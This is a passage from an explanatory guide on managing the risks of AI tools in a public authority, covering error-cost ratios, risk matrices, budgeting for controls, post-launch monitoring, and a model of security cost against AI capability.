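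The network entry assumes that analysts are always right. If a test shows they are wrong 5% of the time in each direction, the top of the band falls from 25% to 0.77%. Using the upper end of the cost ratio's range, which allows for rare disasters, would lower the threshold to 0.06%.

The director of benefits is a better owner for the second tool than the head of the fraud team, who may have a savings target and little reason to look for wrongful flags. Triggers matter because entries go out of date unnoticed. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that the New South Wales agency that collects fines had not revisited the risk assessments for its garnishee order systems since 2023. A garnishee order takes money directly from a debtor's wages or bank account, so a false positive takes money a person already has. The auditor told the agency to keep a current risk assessment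 for every automated tool and to document the accuracy it expects from each.

### Who should approve the cost ratio?

Data scientists can calculate a threshold, but they shouldn't choose the ratio it is based on. For the benefit flag, that ratio compares harm to claimants with money lost to fraud. Someone who answers to the public for both, usually the chief executive or the board, should approve the ratio.

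In a common approach described by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, senior leaders set a "risk appetite", meaning how much risk the organisation will take, and staff turn it into specific limits. ISACA's example is a travel company whose chatbot must keep its error rate below 1% for bookings and inquiries. A single limit like this does not distinguish between types of error, which can differ in cost. The benefit screen is wrong on 5.3% of claims, at a cost of €2.67 million if payments continue during checks. Flagging nothing would be wrong on only 2% of claims but would cost €6 million. A board that set a 3% limit would therefore reject the screen in favour of flagging nothing, and lose more than twice as much.

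The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tolerances for AI risk are often implicit in company policies and practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI developer 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance because the developer's framework referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

Claimants should help to set the ratio for the benefit flag, because they know about losses the authority doesn't record, such as a loan to cover the rent. But they also have an interest in the result, since other people pay for missed fraud. The authority could publish the range of ratios that claimants and fraud investigators suggest, along with its decision. Some disagreements about the ratio won't affect the choice of setting. The present setting costs less than the strict one at any ratio from 6.5 to 233, so someone who favours 7 and someone who favours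 15 can agree on it.

Publishing the reasons also makes the figures harder to manipulate. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that can choose how to measure risk pick a method that puts their system in a lower legal tier. They think the Act implies a method that considers the severity of harm first. Managers could manipulate a cost ratio in a similar way. A manager who wanted to keep stopping payments as soon as the software flagged a claim could put an honest claimant's loss at €800 instead of €4,000, to keep it below the break-even figure of about €880.

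#### Optimism bias

Teams can also underestimate risks without meaning to, and *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes several causes. People tend to expect things to go well, and they stay too close to the first estimate they hear. A high risk rating may also delay a project or force the team to pay for more controls, so the people who know the system best often have a reason to rate it as safe.

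Murphy and Matthews propose replacing general judgements with 64 factors that an assessor can check. For bias, the assessor would ask whether anyone has tested for it, how varied the affected population is and how often such incidents have happened before. These questions are harder to answer with a hopeful guess than "How likely is a biased decision?" However, the method adds up the scores, which can hide how severity and duration multiply.

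The UK National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) recommends early scrutiny and agreed standards to guard against optimism bias. Its suggested questions for audit committees cover risk appetite, data quality and accountability, but not which of a system's errors is worse. A committee could add that question and ask who bears the consequences of each error.

An organisation can also write down its estimates before launch and compare them with the results. Suppose the authority expects to take eight weeks to find a wrongly stopped payment and four weeks to repair it, but finding it takes 20 weeks. At €250 a week, the temporary harm is then €6,000 instead of €3,000. A team whose estimate was wrong by a factor of two should expect the board to question its next one.

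### What a risk grid leaves out

Many organisations would summarise both tools on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Staff rate how likely each risk is and how bad it would be, often from 1 to 5. The cell where the two ratings meet has a colour or score that sets the risk's priority.

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of random pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. The Society of Petroleum Engineers gives the example of a matrix that assigns the top severity score to every loss above $20 million. A $50 billion loss, on the scale of BP's after its 2010 oil spill, would get the same severity score as a loss just over $20 million.

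A grid can also rank risks backwards. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example of a two-by-two grid in which more severe hazards are less frequent. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has one high rating, so the grid classes it as medium. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is classed as low. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.035 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the "low" risk is four times as large. If the two ratings always added up to 0.75, every medium risk would be smaller than every low one, and a manager deciding which of the two to treat first would do better choosing at random than following the grid.

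AI errors often follow this pattern. A network tool's false alarms are frequent and cheap, while its missed attacks are rare and expensive.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but every real infection in the medium category was a larger risk than any in the low category. The grid ranked smaller risks above larger ones only when the researchers added made-up hazards that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that organisations need not abandon grids entirely, but should use them to inform decisions rather than drive them.

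A grid also leaves out the cost ratio, which is needed to set thresholds. Suppose staff rate errors by the benefit flag as "likely" and "moderate". They could not tell from those ratings whether the threshold for acting should be 9% or 58%, or whether a mistake would harm the authority or the claimant.

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends the grid as a practitioner who has also built risk assessment software. He argues that it prompts useful discussion and keeps a workshop on track, and that it is meant to rank risks, not measure them. He accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most apply only when people use a grid alone. He recommends combining it with a precise description of each risk, clear definitions of the ratings and a separate estimate of what each control would cost and save. In his example, water from a leaking pipe could cause someone to slip and suffer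 a minor injury. The risk gets a low rating, but the organisation should probably fix the pipe anyway because hiring a plumber costs little.

Talbot is wrong, though, that adding the two ratings gives the same priorities as multiplying them. Ratings of 5 and 1 have a higher sum than ratings of 2 and 3 (6 versus 5) but a lower product (5 versus 6).

Clearer labels can make a risk grid easier to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. Grids were not always easier to understand than a paragraph of text, but when each step on a scale stood for a fivefold increase, people understood it better if the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) similarly defines likelihood levels that differ by a factor of ten. Even a well-labelled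 grid can distort spending, however. Cambridge's Winton Centre found that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A grid is therefore a reasonable way to decide which tools to discuss first, but a poor way to set a threshold or divide a budget.

### Dividing a limited budget

An organisation should spend each euro where it reduces expected cost the most, unless that would leave it exposed to too large a loss in a very bad year. Suppose the authority has €100,000 a year for controls on its two tools and can choose from this list (the values are invented).

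| Control | Cost a year | Expected cost removed | Removed per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster checks on flagged benefit claims | €40,000 | €200,000 | €5.00 |
| Security analyst, three evenings a week | €30,000 | €110,000 | €3.67 |
| Same analyst, three more evenings | €30,000 | €70,000 | €2.33 |
| Automatic halt if flags or blocks suddenly rise | €30,000 | €25,000 | €0.83 |

If the authority looks only at expected cost, it should buy the first three controls, which together remove €380,000. But a faulty update could make either tool act wrongly on thousands of cases at once. Suppose this raises the average loss in the worst 1% of years, called the tail loss, to €4 million, and the automatic halt would cut it to €1.5 million. Saving €2.5 million in one year in 100 is worth €25,000 a year on average, so the halt costs more than it saves.

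If the board refuses to accept a tail loss above €2 million, the authority must buy the halt anyway. It can fund the halt by giving up the analyst's three extra evenings, the least valuable of the other purchases. The controls then remove €335,000 of expected cost. The limit therefore costs the authority €45,000 a year, and the board can decide whether the protection is worth that much.

The list needs updating after each purchase, because if faster checks have already caught a wrongful flag, the authority can't count catching it again as a benefit of a second control. Some controls also reduce several risks, as Talbot points out, so the authority should add up a control's effects across the whole register.

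*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) applies software to a similar problem in medical AI. The result of any such search depends on how it combines likelihood and severity, and one formula discussed in the paper averages them. A risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1 has a higher average than one with a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 0.4, but less than half the expected harm. Measuring severity in money or another common unit of harm is safer because an organisation can multiply it by a probability and add up the results.

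### Monitoring cost instead of accuracy

After launch, the owner should track the cost of errors as well as their number. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, found that teams mostly compare predictions with outcomes using standard measures such as accuracy and precision. These measures can improve while the harm from errors grows. The table shows two years of the benefit screen, where a false flag costs €300 and a missed fraud costs €3,000.

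| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 4,900 | 3,900 |
| Missed frauds | 400 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Cost of errors per claim | €26.70 | €29.70 |

The software made 800 fewer errors, so its accuracy rose, but the cost of its errors rose by 11% because more of them were missed frauds. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method for telling such a rise from chance. The method raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average loss has risen too far above its original level, and it limits the probability of a false alarm. It works with any loss between 0 and 1, so the authority could count a missed fraud as 1 and a false flag as 0.1.

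The main difficulty is that an organisation often learns late whether a model's decision was right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that confirmation of fraud may have to wait for an investigation or a customer's report, and that a loan may take months to default. Teams therefore watch for changes in the incoming data, but these are only weakly related to how much the model's decisions have worsened.

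Checking a random sample gives better evidence but can be expensive. Only about 0.4% of the claims the benefit screen does not flag are fraudulent, so a check of 1,000 would find about four frauds, too few to detect a modest change in that rate. The authority could learn more by checking a larger share of the claims just below the threshold, where fraud is more common, and correcting for this oversampling when it calculates the total.

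Organisations may fail to monitor their AI models after introducing them. The Australian National Audit Office found no evidence that the country's tax office was monitoring the ongoing performance of the 14 models it had built and introduced since July 2023. The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024. It agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations and planned to introduce monitoring across the organisation by December 2026. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint project by 12 national audit offices, found that governments often evaluate AI projects mainly on efficiency and give less attention to service quality, model performance and risk.

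#### Appeals as data

Appeals arrive sooner than most other evidence and cost the authority nothing extra to collect. Staff should record why each successful appeal was upheld, because a missing document and a mistake by the software need different remedies. But people who appeal are not typical, so the authority also needs to check decisions that nobody challenged.

Suppose an authority stops 2,000 payments, 200 people appeal and 120 win. The successful appeals are 60% of all appeals but 6% of the stopped payments. The authority then checks a random 100 of the 1,800 unchallenged decisions and finds ten mistakes, which suggests about 180 mistakes among the 1,800. Adding the 120 successful appeals gives 300, so about 15% of the decisions were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 22%. A fall in appeals doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, since the authority may have made the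 form harder to complete.

### When to reset the threshold

A change in the base rate can make a model's scores misleading even if the costs stay the same. Suppose the share of fraudulent claims doubles from 2% to 4%, and the new frauds look like the old ones. A claim that the old model scores at 4.7% now has about a 9.1% chance of being fraudulent, by the odds formula. The authority should either correct the scores or check claims that score 4.7% or higher. The National Audit Office warns that outsiders' use of AI could bring public bodies more fraud that is harder to detect, as well as more legitimate and poor-quality claims. The fraud rate could therefore rise or fall.

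A new model needs fresh tests, even if its supplier describes the change as an improvement. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), consultants at the technology firm Thoughtworks, point out in *AI Assurance* that a cloud provider can update a language model without any change to the customer's own software. They recommend keeping a set of test cases and running them continuously, not just at launch. Thoughtworks may benefit from this recommendation because it advises companies on technology, but the authority has no other reliable way to detect an unannounced update.

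New permissions change the cost of a tool's errors. If the network tool wrongly isolates a workstation, the authority loses €40. Suppose the tool gains permission to isolate a server that runs a public website, where a wrongful shutdown costs €4,000. If a missed attack still costs €20,000, the probability of an attack at which the tool should act without review rises from 0.2% to 16.7%. A team that kept the old threshold would shut down the website far too often.

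### Can better AI be worth using less?

An organisation may grant a more capable model more permissions, and these can cost more than the model's extra ability is worth. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of a firm. The paper covers the cost of security breaches, such as an attacker taking over an AI agent and using its access, but not the cost of ordinary mistakes.

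The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). It takes three other quantities as given. These are the AI's capability (θ), the firm's readiness to use it productively (μ) and the severity of a breach (λ), which is lower if the firm can contain the damage. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ) × α − α²/2 − (α / (α + d)) × λ × α × θ − d

The first term is the benefit of using AI, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage, and the last is spending on security. Damage increases with capability in Choi's model because it assumes that firms give more capable systems more access and authority before their controls are ready.

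If λ × θ is above 1, it pays the firm to spend on security, and the best level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Better AI increases θ, but when breaches are severe, the final term can grow faster at first. Deployment falls as capability rises whenever λ is above 1 and θ is below λ.

For illustration, Choi bases λ on IBM's estimates of the average cost of a data breach in 2024, with the global average of $4.88 million set to 1. This makes λ 0.71 for retail and 2 for healthcare. The table shows the best level of deployment when μ is 2, as an index, not a percentage.

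| Capability (θ) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Healthcare | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.68 |

The retailer uses more AI as it improves. The healthcare firm uses less until capability reaches 2, then gradually uses more.

These numbers are not forecasts for real firms, because the turning point depends on Choi's choice to set the average breach at 1. Choi's model also leaves out the possibility that more capable AI is harder to attack. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed, but acknowledges that such surveys don't show that more capable systems get more authority. If a firm keeps authority fixed as capability rises, the effect disappears. The public authority can therefore upgrade its AI system without extending the system's permissions,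 and decide on each new permission separately.

External costs make the problem worse. In Choi's financial services example, a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. The firm's own best level of deployment is 1.84, but a regulator who could limit only deployment would reduce it to 0.26.

### The cost of not using AI

Rejecting a tool also has costs, so the register should compare each tool with what the authority would do without it. Staff make mistakes too (about 44% of the Michigan fraud findings that involved staff were wrong), and the authority should measure their mistakes on the same kinds of case and with the same error costs. In the benefit example, checking all 100,000 claims by hand would cost €5 million even if staff made no mistakes, while the software's errors would cost €2.67 million if payments continued during checks.

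Slow decisions also harm people. If a household loses €250 for each week it waits for a benefit, deciding 10,000 valid claims a week sooner saves claimants €2.5 million. At €4,000 for each wrongful refusal, that would offset up to 625 extra wrongful refusals, or 6.25% of the claims. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of speed, because the first week without income usually does less damage than the twelfth. As with faster decisions on veterans' claims, the few people wrongly refused would each lose far more than the many others would each gain.

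The authority should count only the time savings that reach claimants. According to the National Audit Office, evidence from governments and companies suggests that promised productivity gains have not yet produced substantial financial savings. Speeding up one task may achieve little if the case then waits for somebody's approval. If software saves each member of staff ten minutes a day but claimants still wait six weeks, the authority should not count the €2.5 million as a benefit.
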